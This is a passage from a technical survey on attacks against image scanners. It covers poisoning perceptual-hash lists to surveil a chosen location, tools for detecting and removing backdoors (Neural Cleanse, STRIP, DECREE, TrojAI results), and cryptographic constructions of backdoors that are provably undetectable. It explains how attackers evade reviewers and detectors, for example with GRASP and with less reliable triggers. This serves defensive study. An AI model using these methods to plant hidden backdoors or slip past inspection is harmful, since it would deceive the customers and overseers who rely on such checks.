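The attacker could list the hash of every photograph they can take of the place, but visitors would still stand somewhere else or tilt the phone differently. A very long set of additions would also cause more false matches and attract the curator's attention. The attacker therefore wants the best set $U$ of only $k$ hashes. If $I$ is a random photograph that someone might take there, the aim is to maximise

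$$\Pr_I\Big[\min_{h\in U} D\big(h,P(I)\big)\le t\Big],$$

the probability that at least one added hash lies within the matching threshold $t$ of the photograph's own hash.

This is a covering problem. Each entry covers every hash within the threshold, and the attacker has to choose $k$ entries that together cover as many photographs as possible. Suppose the threshold is 1 bit and three photographs have the hashes 11110001, 11100000 and 11010000. Any two of these differ in two bits, so listing one catches only its own photograph. But 11110000 is one bit away from all three, so listing it catches them all, even though it isn't the hash of any of them.

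Finding the best set is impractical for real hashes. The classic version of the problem, in which the regions must cover every possible code, is already NP-complete. Hooda and colleagues settle for an approximation and group similar hashes into clusters, whose centres become the new entries. Their method, a Gaussian mixture model, treats the hashes as points scattered around $k$ centres. Each centre $\mu_j$ has a spread $\Sigma_j$ and a share $\pi_j$ of the points. The program first calculates how strongly each hash $x_i$ belongs to each centre,

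$$w_{ij}=\frac{\pi_j\,\mathcal N(x_i\mid\mu_j,\Sigma_j)}{\sum_{l}\pi_l\,\mathcal N(x_i\mid\mu_l,\Sigma_l)},$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the density of the normal distribution. It then moves each centre to the weighted average of the hashes,

$$\mu_j=\frac{\sum_i w_{ij}\,x_i}{\sum_i w_{ij}},$$

updates the spreads and shares, rounds the centre to zeros and ones, and repeats.

The earlier version used a simpler clustering method and explained why clustering should help. Let $d$ be the distance from a photograph's hash to the nearest added one. By Markov's inequality,

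$$\Pr[d\ge t]\le \frac{\mathbb E[d]}{t}.$$

If the threshold is 23 bits and the average distance is 15, the scanner can miss at most 65% of the photographs. Reducing the average distance lowers that limit, but it isn't quite the same as maximising coverage, because clustering also moves entries towards unusual photographs that will never be within the threshold of any entry.

### Getting past the reviewers

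A curator would reject photographs of a hotel room, so the attacker submits illegal pictures altered to have hashes close to the chosen codes.

Several reviewers wouldn't necessarily stop this. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, analysts review each item at least three times before its hash joins the shared list. *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?* (Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou, 2026) found that practice varies between organisations and that some rely on two reviewers. In its experiment with Dutch police experts, adding a third reviewer revealed disagreement in 8% of cases. A third opinion therefore helps in deciding whether a picture is illegal, but here the picture is illegal, and all three reviewers would be right to say so.

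A thousand extra entries would not stand out by number either. According to its *All-time hash data*, the Internet Watch Foundation added 317,101 newly identified images and videos to its list in 2025, an average of about 870 a day.

Hooda and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that the reviewers would accept the altered pictures. They limited the changes to 8 of 255 brightness steps per value, which is hard to see, but they don't report how close the resulting hashes came to the chosen ones. An entry whose hash is some way from the chosen one will miss some of the photographs it was supposed to catch. The omission matters more for PDQ, because Prokos and colleagues could make PDQ hashes exactly equal only by covering the pictures in noise.

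### Six places and a thousand hashes

The researchers built a list of 500,000 hashes from ImageNet pictures, which stood in for illegal images, and set aside 5,000 others for the attacker to alter. They tested PDQ and a deep hash that converts the output of an SSCD copy-detection network to 256 bits. Two hashes matched if they differed in at most about 75 bits for PDQ and 23 for the deep hash. At these thresholds, each system wrongly flagged about 0.2% of harmless pictures.

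Four of the places were tourist sights. For each, the attacker had between 200 and 700 photographs from Instagram, and the researchers tested the altered list on 100 to 200 others. The other two places were university rooms. One researcher filmed each room as the attacker, and another filmed it as a visitor with a different phone. This gave about 45,000 video frames per room for choosing the hashes and 10,000 for testing. For every place, the researchers added tilted and shifted copies until the attacker had 100,000 pictures. They then added 1,000 hashes to the list, or 0.2% of its length. The table shows the share of test photographs that the scanner flagged.

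| Place | Deep hash | PDQ |
|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 44.5% | 18.3% |
| Room 2 | 77.3% | 42.4% |
| Leaning Tower of Pisa | 29.9% | 12.8% |
| Stonehenge | 24.7% | 25.8% |
| Pyramids of Giza | 20.9% | 23.8% |
| Lennon Wall | 20.0% | 19.3% |
| Average | 36.2% | 23.7% |

The paper's best-case figures of 61% for the deep hash and 31% for PDQ are averages over the two rooms. Hooda and colleagues attribute the higher rates in the rooms to the attacker having more pictures. The rooms were probably also an easier test, because neighbouring video frames are almost identical and a researcher panning round a room doesn't take the pictures a guest would. At the tourist sights, where the photographs came from real visitors, the averages were 24% and 20%, so the deep hash had little advantage.

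The next table shows the average over all six places for different numbers of added hashes. It compares clustering with picking hashes at random from the attacker's own pictures.

| Hashes added | Deep hash, clustered | Deep hash, random | PDQ, clustered | PDQ, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 22% | 13% | 13% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 36% | 25% | 24% | 16% |
| 5,000 | 42% | 32% | 29% | 22% |

Clustering helps most when the attacker can add only a few entries. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 entries raises the rate by only about 5 percentage points. Hooda and colleagues say the rate grows from 15% to 53% between 500 and 5,000 hashes, but their results for the six places don't support such a steep rise. The paper's earlier version gives the same two percentages for 1,000 and 20,000 hashes, so they were probably left over from that version.

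On Places365, a large collection of ordinary scenes, the added hashes raised the average false positive rate from 0.412% to 0.474% for the deep hash and from 0.218% to 0.267% for PDQ. The researchers argue that the attack can therefore go unnoticed by a service among the scanner's normal mistakes.

The new entries caused a disproportionate share of the false matches, even though the total looks harmless. They lengthened the list by 0.2% but increased false matches by 15% under the deep hash and 22% under PDQ. On average, they each matched harmless scenes roughly 75 times as often as the other entries under the deep hash, and 110 times as often under PDQ. A service that counted matches for each entry might therefore spot them. The gap could be smaller on a real list, because the other entries here came from ImageNet, which mostly shows objects and animals, while the test pictures all showed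 scenes.

### Changed light, moved furniture and people in the way

Because a room may look different after the attacker films it, Hooda and colleagues repeated the test with three lighting conditions and three arrangements of the furniture, choosing the hashes under one condition and testing them under another. Overall, the share of photographs flagged fell from 57% to 36% in unfamiliar light and to 32% with the furniture moved. The averages for the two rooms were very different.

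| Condition | Deep hash, Room 1 | Deep hash, Room 2 | PDQ, Room 1 | PDQ, Room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lighting | 56% | 86% | 28% | 62% |
| Different lighting | 28% | 67% | 21% | 33% |
| Same furniture layout | 59% | 81% | 31% | 47% |
| Different layout | 21% | 81% | 12% | 17% |

With the deep hash, moving the furniture made the attacker lose nearly two thirds of the photographs in Room 1 and none in Room 2. Two rooms are too few to tell which result is more typical.

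These figures are probably too favourable to the attacker. The 2024 paper presents them as results for the SSCD hash, but the earlier version reports the same drops for NeuralHash. In the NeuralHash experiment, the team added 5,000 hashes to a list of 100,000, a share 25 times as large as in the main 2024 test.

People in a picture also make the room harder to detect. When the attacker had filmed the room empty, the deep hash flagged 65% of pictures with nobody in front of the camera, 22% of those in which a person filled a quarter of the frame, and none in which a person filled more than 35%. An attacker who wants to know who was there is therefore most likely to miss close-up selfies, while people who stood further back or appeared in another guest's photograph are easier to find.

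The team also tried to design an object, perhaps a piece of abstract art, that would give every photograph containing it the same hash. The attacker could then put the object in the room and add only one entry to the list. The team did not succeed, and suspects that these hashes depend too much on the exact arrangement of the whole picture.

### Catching more copies also catches more of the room

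Loosening the matching threshold to find more edited copies also makes each added hash match more photographs of the room. When Hooda and colleagues varied the threshold, the share of room photographs flagged usually rose faster than the share of edited copies found, especially when the copies had medium or heavy changes to their colours, brightness and cropping.

They then looked for a threshold strict enough to prevent surveillance. The table shows roughly what share of edited copies the scanner would find before and after the change. At the looser settings, the scanner also flagged more than 40% of the photographs of the target.

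| Hash | Threshold, share of bits | Light edits | Medium edits | Heavy edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep hash | 10% | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| Deep hash | 2% | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| PDQ | 32% | 80% | 30% | 15% |
| PDQ | 17% | 35% | 15% | 5% |

These figures also match the earlier NeuralHash experiment. They suggest that a deep hash would lose nearly all its value as a copy detector if its operator relied on the threshold alone to prevent this attack. For PDQ, the conflict is less severe than it looks. Its designers recommend a threshold of about 30 bits, which is already stricter than the 17%, or about 43 bits, that Hooda and colleagues propose as a defence. A service that follows the designers' advice therefore already misses the copies that a looser threshold would find.

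Designers usually choose a threshold by loosening it until false positives become a nuisance, which doesn't account for this risk. Poisoning the list barely changes the false positive rate and doesn't show up in recall on known images. Designers would also have to test what share of photos taken in an unrelated room a small set of extra entries can match.

They could also try to change the hash itself. The experiment varies the threshold of a given hash, so it doesn't prove that a better copy detector is always better at watching rooms. In principle, a network could learn to match a cropped copy of a photograph without matching two photographs of the same room taken by different people. Copy-detection training already aims at this, but the SSCD results show that it doesn't fully succeed.

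### How far the results carry over

The experiment's scanner matched pictures much more loosely than a large service could. If people share 4.5 billion pictures a day, a false positive rate of 0.2% means 9 million wrongly flagged pictures daily. Real lists are also longer. By the end of 2025, NCMEC had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, about 24 times as many as the test list held. At the same threshold, and with similar entries, a list of that length would wrongly flag nearly 5% of harmless pictures. A service would have to tighten the threshold, and the added hashes would then catch fewer pictures of the room. They would have caught very few under Apple's design, which the earlier version describes as requiring exact matches.

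Using ImageNet in place of illegal images makes it uncertain whether the attack would be easier or harder with a real list. If a real list contains many indoor scenes, entries for a hotel room would be less conspicuous, and the attacker might need to alter the illegal pictures less to reach the chosen hashes. But harmless photographs of other rooms might then match the genuine entries more often, which would push the service towards a stricter threshold.

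The attacker also has to see the flagged pictures. Hooda and colleagues suggest that a government could get them by passing a law that requires the service to forward every match, by obtaining a wiretap order, or by recruiting an employee. They expect the government to sort the pictures automatically or by hand, since it would also receive the scanner's ordinary mistakes. If the service's own staff review matches before anything leaves the company, they will see holiday photos and hotel furniture instead of the abuse images they expected. One such picture would look like a normal false positive, but dozens from the same room might make a reviewer ask which hash list entries they had matched.

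## Tools for detecting planted triggers

A poisoned hash list leaves the hash function unchanged, so no test of the model can reveal it. Researchers have built many tools that look for the changes a backdoor makes to a model, but nearly all of these tools are for classifiers with a planted trigger. They differ mainly in whether the inspector needs the training data, the finished model, or the pictures people submit to it.

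### Searching the training data

An inspector with the training set can look for poisoned pictures. In activation clustering, a program runs every training picture through the finished network, records the output of the last hidden layer, and splits the records for each label into two groups. If an attacker has added a white square to pictures of dogs and labelled them as birds, the real birds tend to fall into one group and the dogs into the other, because the network relies on different features to classify them. A small, clearly separate group may therefore indicate poisoned pictures.

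The spectral signatures method looks for the same difference without forming groups. For all pictures with one label, the program takes the hidden-layer outputs $h_i$, subtracts their average $\bar h$, and finds the direction $v$ in which they vary most. Each picture then gets the score

$$s_i = \big(v\cdot(h_i-\bar h)\big)^2.$$

The inspector removes the pictures with the highest scores and retrains the network. Suppose 5% of the pictures labelled "bird" are poisoned, and their average output is 10 units away from that of the real birds. This gap adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 10², or 4.75, to the variance along the line between the two averages. If real birds have a variance of about 1 in every direction, $v$, the direction of greatest variance, will point along that line, and the poisoned pictures will score about 90 while real birds score about 1. If the gap is only 2 units, it adds 0.19, which ordinary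 differences between birds could easily hide.

Neither method helps a customer who has only the model, and a dishonest supplier could hand over a cleaned copy of the data.

### Reconstructing the trigger

An inspector who has only the model and some clean pictures can search for a trigger computationally. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known method, trigger inversion. The researchers reasoned that a backdoor creates a shortcut to one label, so making the model assign that label to every picture should require a much smaller change than for any other label.

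A candidate trigger consists of a pattern of colours $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where the mask is 1 the pattern replaces the picture, and where it is 0 the picture stays as it was. For each label $t$, the program looks for the smallest trigger that works on nearly all the clean pictures $x$:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \operatorname*{mean}_x\,\ell\big(f((1-m)\,x+m\,\Delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\sum_{i,j}|m_{ij}|.$$

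The first term falls as the classifier $f$ assigns more of the altered pictures to $t$, and the second penalises large masks. The program adjusts $\lambda$ as it runs so that the trigger makes $f$ assign more than 99% of the pictures to $t$.

Suppose an inspector runs this on a ten-class network in which a white square of nine pixels makes any picture a "bird". The search might produce triggers of these sizes, in pixels:

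| Plane | Car | Bird | Cat | Deer | Dog | Frog | Horse | Ship | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 121 | 8 | 72 | 90 | 85 | 103 | 110 | 134 | 60 |

The median trigger size is 94, and the median distance from that median is 19. Multiplying 19 by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, gives 28.2. A label's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by 28.2. The index is 86/28.2, or about 3, for "bird" and 1.2 for "lorry", which has the next smallest trigger. Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor when an unusually small trigger has an index above 2, so it would flag only "bird".

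Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. The anomaly index was above 3 for every backdoored network and below 2 for every clean one. In a network that recognises 1,283 faces, however, the method also flagged 23 labels that had no backdoor. The reconstructed triggers worked at least as well as the originals but didn't always look like them. In one network, the attacker's trigger covered 3,481 pixels, while the reconstruction covered only 311, in a different part of the image.

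The method works only when the trigger is small and few classes have one. On traffic sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, it failed when the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. It also failed when more than 8 of the 43 sign classes had their own triggers, because small triggers were then no longer unusual.

Later researchers found other weaknesses in Neural Cleanse. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that its search can find an almost perfect trigger for a class with no backdoor. For "airplane", the trigger looked like an actual airplane. The search can also get stuck before it finds a real patch. In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021), the attacker plants a backdoor that becomes effective when a customer compresses the model, for example to fit it on a phone. Neural Cleanse distinguished these models from clean ones at least moderately well in only 7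 of 36 settings. It also missed every backdoor that *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) built into the structure of a network. Neural Cleanse is sensitive to its settings, so poor configuration may explain some of these failures.

### Learning from other models

Another approach is to collect many clean and backdoored networks, describe each by a list of numbers, and train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart.

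A team from the International Computer Science Institute built a program to detect backdoors from a network's weights. For each layer, it computes simple statistics such as the mean, spread and extreme values of the weights. It also arranges the weights in a matrix and computes its singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. A standard machine-learning method such as a random forest then learns which combinations of these numbers suggest a backdoor. Checking a new network is fast and requires no images.

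In *Universal Litmus Patterns Revealing Backdoor Attacks in CNNs*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2020) designed a few test patterns, fed them to each network and used its outputs to classify it as clean or corrupted.

Both methods need many example networks, preferably similar to the one under inspection. The examples also have to contain the right kind of backdoor, which the inspector must guess.

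### Checking pictures as they arrive

A service that has already deployed a model can check each incoming picture for a trigger. STRIP does this by blending the picture with a series of clean ones. For each blend, it takes the probabilities $p_c$ that the network gives to the labels and computes their entropy,

$$-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c.$$

Blending a photograph of a dog with one of a ship or a car usually makes the network's prediction uncertain. If the photograph contains a trigger that survives the blending, the network still assigns a high probability to the trigger's target label, such as "bird". A low average entropy across the blends therefore indicates a trigger. With ten labels, entropy ranges from 0 bits, when the network assigns all the probability to one label, to 3.3 bits, when it assigns equal probability to all ten. The test can miss triggers that blending destroys and triggers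 that work only on certain classes.

Wang and colleagues built a filter that monitors the network's internal activity. It reconstructs the trigger, finds the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that respond to it most, and rejects pictures that activate them strongly. When set to wrongly reject 5% of clean pictures, the filter missed fewer than 2% of triggered pictures in four networks with simple patches as triggers. In two networks whose attackers had designed the trigger around particular neurons, it missed 4.3% and 28.5%.

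*TED-LaST* (2025), a newer detector designed to catch attackers who try to evade detection, also sets its threshold to reject 5% of normal pictures and calls this rate acceptable in practice. At that rate, a large scanner would reject more than 200 million clean pictures a day, which wouldn't be acceptable.

### The TrojAI competition

The largest test of such tools was TrojAI, a programme that the research agency of the US intelligence services ran from 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) explains that the programme concentrated on finished models and left out methods that search the training data.

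The organisers trained 19,264 models for the competition, about half of them with backdoors. The models covered images, text, malware detection and game-playing agents. In each round, the teams received some models, were told which had backdoors, and submitted a detector, which the organisers ran on models the teams had never seen. The opening round in June 2020 had 1,000 training models and two hidden test sets of 100 models each. Later rounds generally supplied fewer training models, to encourage detectors that needed fewer examples.

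The organisers trained many of the early image classifiers on pictures of traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, with a coloured polygon as the trigger. They then made the triggers more selective. Some worked only on one class of sign, in one position or in one colour, and others were photo filters covering the whole picture. To teach a network such a condition, they also trained it on pictures in which the polygon appeared on the wrong class but the label stayed correct. They tried to make the networks accurate and resistant to adversarial images so that detectors wouldn't mistake ordinary errors for backdoors, but false alarms remained a major problem.

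The main score became the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The table shows trigger inversion results from three groups, led by Purdue University, the research institute SRI, and Indiana University.

| Image round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
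| Classification, June 2020 | 0.91 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Classification, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Classification, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Classification, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Classification, September 2022 | Not reported | 0.86 | Not reported |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | Not reported | Not reported |

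The best scores stayed around 0.9 as the triggers became harder to detect, but this took a lot of work between rounds. In August 2022, detectors had ten minutes per model, while several existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, needed 50 hours on average. ICSI's detector, which used weight statistics, scored 0.99 in one malware round but only 0.75 on object detection in February 2023, where Purdue's detector scored 0.93.

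High scores in one round often didn't carry over to the next. The organisers tested detectors from three consecutive image classification rounds on models from the other two. One team's detectors did well on the December 2020 models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Purdue's team did better, and some of its February 2021 detectors also worked well on the August 2020 models. Results also depended on details that a customer can't choose, such as the number of classes. In September 2022, the better detectors correctly judged 87% of networks with more than 15 classes but only 76% of those with fewer.

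Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. Weight analysis is faster and works best on small models when the inspector has reference models to learn from. Accidental backdoors, like the birthday-cake trigger in CLIP, make it harder to tell a flawed model from a sabotaged one. Reese and colleagues consider completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem, and they advise organisations to combine several safeguards, including checking where a model came from and monitoring it after deployment.

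### Newer benchmarks and attackers who know the detector

Two benchmarks from May 2026 contain thousands of image classifiers each. One, from *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, uses 21 attacks and has a main set of 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models. The paper sets its detection threshold to flag fewer than 5% of clean models. About 92% of the models in the main set are backdoored, whereas most models a customer might download presumably aren't. If one model in a thousand had a backdoor, a detector with a 5% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 50 clean models for every backdoored one, even if it caught every backdoor.

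*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) covers 382 clean models and 4,320 backdoored ones, whose triggers all send every class to one label. It adds 240 models that the researchers backdoored using two attacks designed to defeat their own detector. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate defences, recommends always including an attacker who tries to defeat the specific defence being tested, and notes that many studies don't.

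Some detectors are too slow to include in every benchmark. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tests five established detectors, including Neural Cleanse, and counts a detection as correct only if the detector also names the target class. The researchers left out UNICORN, a strong detector, from their test on 200 classes because it took too long to run. UNICORN extends trigger inversion to filters and other triggers that aren't patches. According to Reese and colleagues, its reconstructed triggers worked 95.6% of the time on average across eight kinds of attack.

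Trigger inversion can find a trigger in small steps because slightly wrong versions of the trigger usually work too. A TrojAI team used this to design GRASP, which changes how the network responds to inputs close to the trigger. The resulting backdoors still worked but evaded detectors that search in small steps.

An attacker can also make a backdoor harder for some detectors to find by accepting a trigger that works less often. In a TrojAI round on large language models, four detectors had perfect scores on the official test models, but the worst of the four did about as well as guessing on models with less reliable triggers. The same change had little effect on detectors in an earlier text round, where the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05.

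Trigger inversion remains a good test for small, fixed trigger patches in classifiers. Detectors trained on other models are useful when the inspector has many models similar to the one being tested. Neither method has been shown to work against an attacker who designs the backdoor to evade it.

### Detectors for encoders

Neural Cleanse tests a model one label at a time, so it can't be run directly on an image encoder, which has no labels. An inspector can build a classifier on top of the encoder and test that instead, but the results are unreliable. Jia and colleagues found that the anomaly index stayed below 2 for all the classifiers they built on their backdoored encoders. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Neural Cleanse detected a backdoor, with an index of 2.18, when the classifier included the attacker's target class. It missed the same backdoor in two classifiers that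 didn't include the target, where the indices were 1.23 and 1.49.

The DECREE method from that paper tests the encoder directly. The average cosine similarity between pictures with the trigger was 0.99 in one backdoored encoder and 0.29 in a clean one. DECREE looks for the smallest patch that raises the similarity above 0.99. Here $T$ adds the patch to a picture, $E$ is the encoder and $|m|$ is the size of the mask:

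$$\min_{m,\Delta}|m|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \operatorname*{mean}_{p,q}\,\cos\big(E(T(x_p)),\,E(T(x_q))\big)>0.99.$$

The program adds a random patch to a batch of pictures and adjusts the patch until all the pictures have similar embeddings. It then shrinks the patch as far as it can and reports a backdoor if the patch covers less than a tenth of the picture. A search takes 15 to 20 seconds on small encoders, and the pictures don't have to come from the encoder's training data.

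DECREE found 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 2 of 111 clean ones. The three it missed were CLIP encoders whose target was a caption. Because several captions can describe the same target, the triggered pictures cluster less tightly.

The detector DECREE failed to detect an encoder trained to keep the embeddings of triggered pictures apart, but this training also lowered the attack success rate from 99.9% to 69.9%. DECREE may also miss triggers that cover the whole picture.

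### Would they work on a hash?

Very little published work directly tests whether these tools work on perceptual hashes. Zhou and colleagues tried three classifier detectors on their backdoored search hash, and none was reliable. DECREE's results on encoders are more encouraging, since a deep hash is a kind of encoder. Nobody appears to have tested any of these tools on a hash that secretly recognises a face. The closest evidence is from Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2021), who studied classifiers with backdoors that respond to a few chosen, unaltered pictures. They report that existing detectors fail on these backdoors because there is no trigger to reconstruct, and they propose a new detector for them. A hidden face recogniser also responds to new photographs, so it is a broader target, but there is still no patch for an inspector to find.

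The rest is inference. Activation clustering and spectral signatures both compare pictures with the same label, but a copy detector's training data has no categories. An inspector with the data Jain and colleagues used wouldn't need either method. Checking for labels that cover unrelated pictures would find the target's photographs, unless the supplier had removed them first.

Neural Cleanse could treat each entry on the hash list as a class and look for the smallest patch that makes any picture match it. At the 14.6 seconds per label that Wang and colleagues needed for their face recogniser, a list of 12 million hashes would take more than five years on one graphics card. For a planted patch, DECREE doesn't need to search for each hash separately, because it looks for any point where embeddings gather. To expose a hidden face recogniser, either method would have to find a patch that makes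 ordinary pictures resemble the target's photographs. The network learned from portraits in which the face is large, so the patch might also have to be large, and both methods treat large patches as normal.

Classifiers trained on other models don't assume that a trigger exists, so they are the most promising tools for finding a hidden second task. An inspector could train many honest and dual-purpose hashes, each with a different target, and then train a classifier to tell them apart by their weights. MNTD, which also trains a classifier on models, uses 4,096 of them. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* reports that training a single backdoored encoder takes 48 hours, and at that rate 4,096 models would take about 22 years on one machine. Results from TrojAI also suggest that the classifier might fail on a supplier's hash if its design differs from the training examples.

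STRIP could blend a picture with others and check whether its hash, rather than its label, stays the same. This might reveal a strong patch. It is less likely to flag a photograph of the target, because a good copy detector should tolerate some changes to any picture. The activation filter would need photographs of the target to learn which neurons to monitor, and an inspector who had those photographs could simply test whether their hashes cluster.

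### Removing a backdoor

A customer who can't replace a suspicious model can try to repair it. Pruning switches off neurons that seem to serve the backdoor, fine-tuning continues training the model on trusted pictures, and fine-pruning combines the two.

Wang and colleagues pruned the neurons that responded most to the reconstructed trigger. In the traffic-sign network, switching off 30% of the neurons in one layer reduced attack success to nearly zero and lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points. In a face recogniser, the same approach lowered accuracy from 97.6% to 81.4%, because the layer had only 160 neurons and most of them also helped to recognise faces. Pruning an earlier layer instead lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. Pruning failed on a network whose reconstructed trigger was very different from the real one. After pruning, the reconstructed trigger worked only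 10% of the time, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87% of the time.

Unlearning was more reliable. The researchers added the reconstructed trigger to some training pictures, kept the correct labels and briefly retrained the network. The table compares this with retraining on clean pictures alone. Each cell gives accuracy on ordinary pictures, then attack success, in per cent.

| Network | Before | Unlearning | Clean pictures only |
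|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.5 / 99.9 | 97.7 / 0.6 | 97.4 / 93.4 |
| Traffic signs | 96.5 / 97.4 | 92.9 / 0.1 | 92.0 / 95.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.5 / 97.2 | 97.9 / 6.7 | 97.8 / 95.1 |
| Faces, 65 people | 95.7 / 97.0 | 97.4 / 6.1 | 97.7 / 93.3 |
| Faces, 2,622 people, square trigger | 70.8 / 99.9 | 79.2 / 3.7 | 79.5 / 10.9 |

Retraining on clean images alone left the backdoor almost intact in four of these five networks. It worked much better on the fifth, where the attacker had adjusted a few specific neurons instead of training the whole network on poisoned images.

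TrojAI scored repairs by a measure called fidelity:

$$\frac{\text{attack success before}-\text{attack success after}}{\text{attack success before}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}.$$

A repair that reduces attack success from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 90% to 81% has a fidelity of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. In the 2024 image round, a simple pruning method scored 0.52. After pruning, triggers still worked 24% of the time, and accuracy was 71% on the backdoored networks and 51% on networks that had never had a backdoor. Pruning every model as a precaution could therefore ruin good ones. SRI's best method, which corrects the network's internal activity while it runs, reduced attack success to 7% and kept accuracy at 96% or more. Building it required 288 example networks, half of them backdoored.

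After repairing a hashing model, curators would have to recompute their whole list of hashes. Unlearning a hidden face recogniser would also require photographs of the person it recognises, because there is no trigger to reconstruct. Fine-tuning on ordinary copies of images might weaken the hidden function, but Jain and colleagues did not test this.

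## Backdoors that inspection can miss

An attacker can carefully design a backdoor to evade any particular detector, but a better detector may then find it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, however, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that for some kinds of model an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical test will ever find, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

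### What "undetectable" means

The attacker is a company that trains a classifier for a customer. The company uses one program to train the classifier and produce a secret key. A second program uses the key to alter any input slightly so that the classifier's answer changes.

Let $h$ be a classifier from an honest training program and $\tilde h$ one from the attacker's. A test $A$ examines a classifier and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

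$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\big|$$

shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$ as the security parameter $n$ grows. Efficient means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. A test may still flag backdoored models, but it will flag honest ones almost equally often.

Black-box undetectability holds against inspectors who can only submit inputs and read outputs, while white-box undetectability is a stronger guarantee that also holds against inspectors who have all the model's weights.

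### A signature as the trigger

The black-box construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret signing key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone can check it with a public key. Without the secret key, nobody can produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures for many other messages.

Goldwasser and colleagues split each input into three parts: most of the content $w$, a single bit $y$, and a space $\sigma$ for a signature. The backdoored classifier is

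$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y),\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The attacker sets $y$ to choose the answer, signs the result and writes the signature into $\sigma$. The lowest bits of some pixel values in a photograph could hold the signature. A signature of 512 bits, a common length, would change at most 512 of the 388,800 values in a colour picture of 360 by 360 pixels, each by one brightness step.

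The theorem applies to every training procedure and assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all of modern cryptography needs the same assumption. The theorem holds because the two classifiers differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester who found a difference would have forged a signature.

Trigger inversion fails too, because it needs nearly correct triggers to have some effect, and a signature with one wrong bit has none.

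Someone who inspects the network could still find the signature check, although they couldn't use it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a few network layers can perform the check, but don't prove that those layers would look natural.

Retraining may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a network made of three identical copies and a final unit that takes a majority vote. Training measures how a small change to each weight affects the output. Here a change to one weight affects at most one copy, which the other two outvote, so every measured effect is zero and training leaves the weights unchanged. Someone inspecting the network would notice the three copies, though.

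This backdoor would be awkward to use in an image scanner because the signature covers the exact content of the picture, so recompressing or resizing the file would normally invalidate it. Error-correcting codes could make the backdoor tolerate some noise.

### A backdoor in the random numbers

The white-box construction applies to a model called random Fourier features:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big).$$

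The program draws the lists $g_i$ and the numbers $b_i$ at random and never changes them. Training sets only the weights $w_i$.

An honest supplier draws each entry of $g_i$ from a normal distribution. The attacker picks a secret pattern $s$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $g_i\cdot s$ is very close to a number halfway between two integers, such as 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5. If $g_i\cdot s$ is 2.5, adding $s$ to the input increases the angle in that term by $5\pi$, which changes the term's sign because $\cos(\theta+5\pi)=-\cos\theta$. The same happens in every term, so the sum changes sign and the classifier gives the opposite answer. The pattern alters only a small fraction of the input values.

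To detect the backdoor, an inspector would have to distinguish these lists from ordinary random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient method for doing this would also solve problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. They assume that at least one of two such problems is hard even for a quantum computer. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar assumptions. The proof that the trigger works assumes that the sum is never too close to zero on ordinary inputs.

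A malicious supplier can plant a backdoor by running the prescribed training program on the prescribed data and tampering only with the random numbers. A customer who asked for proof that the supplier ran the program would miss the backdoor, unless the customer also supplied the random numbers or checked how the supplier drew them.

However, anyone who sees one input before and after the alteration can subtract them to get the secret $s$, then use it on any other input. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that a person without the key can efficiently find adversarial changes at least as strong as those the key provides, so the hidden key gives its owner no special power.

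### The gap to ordinary image networks

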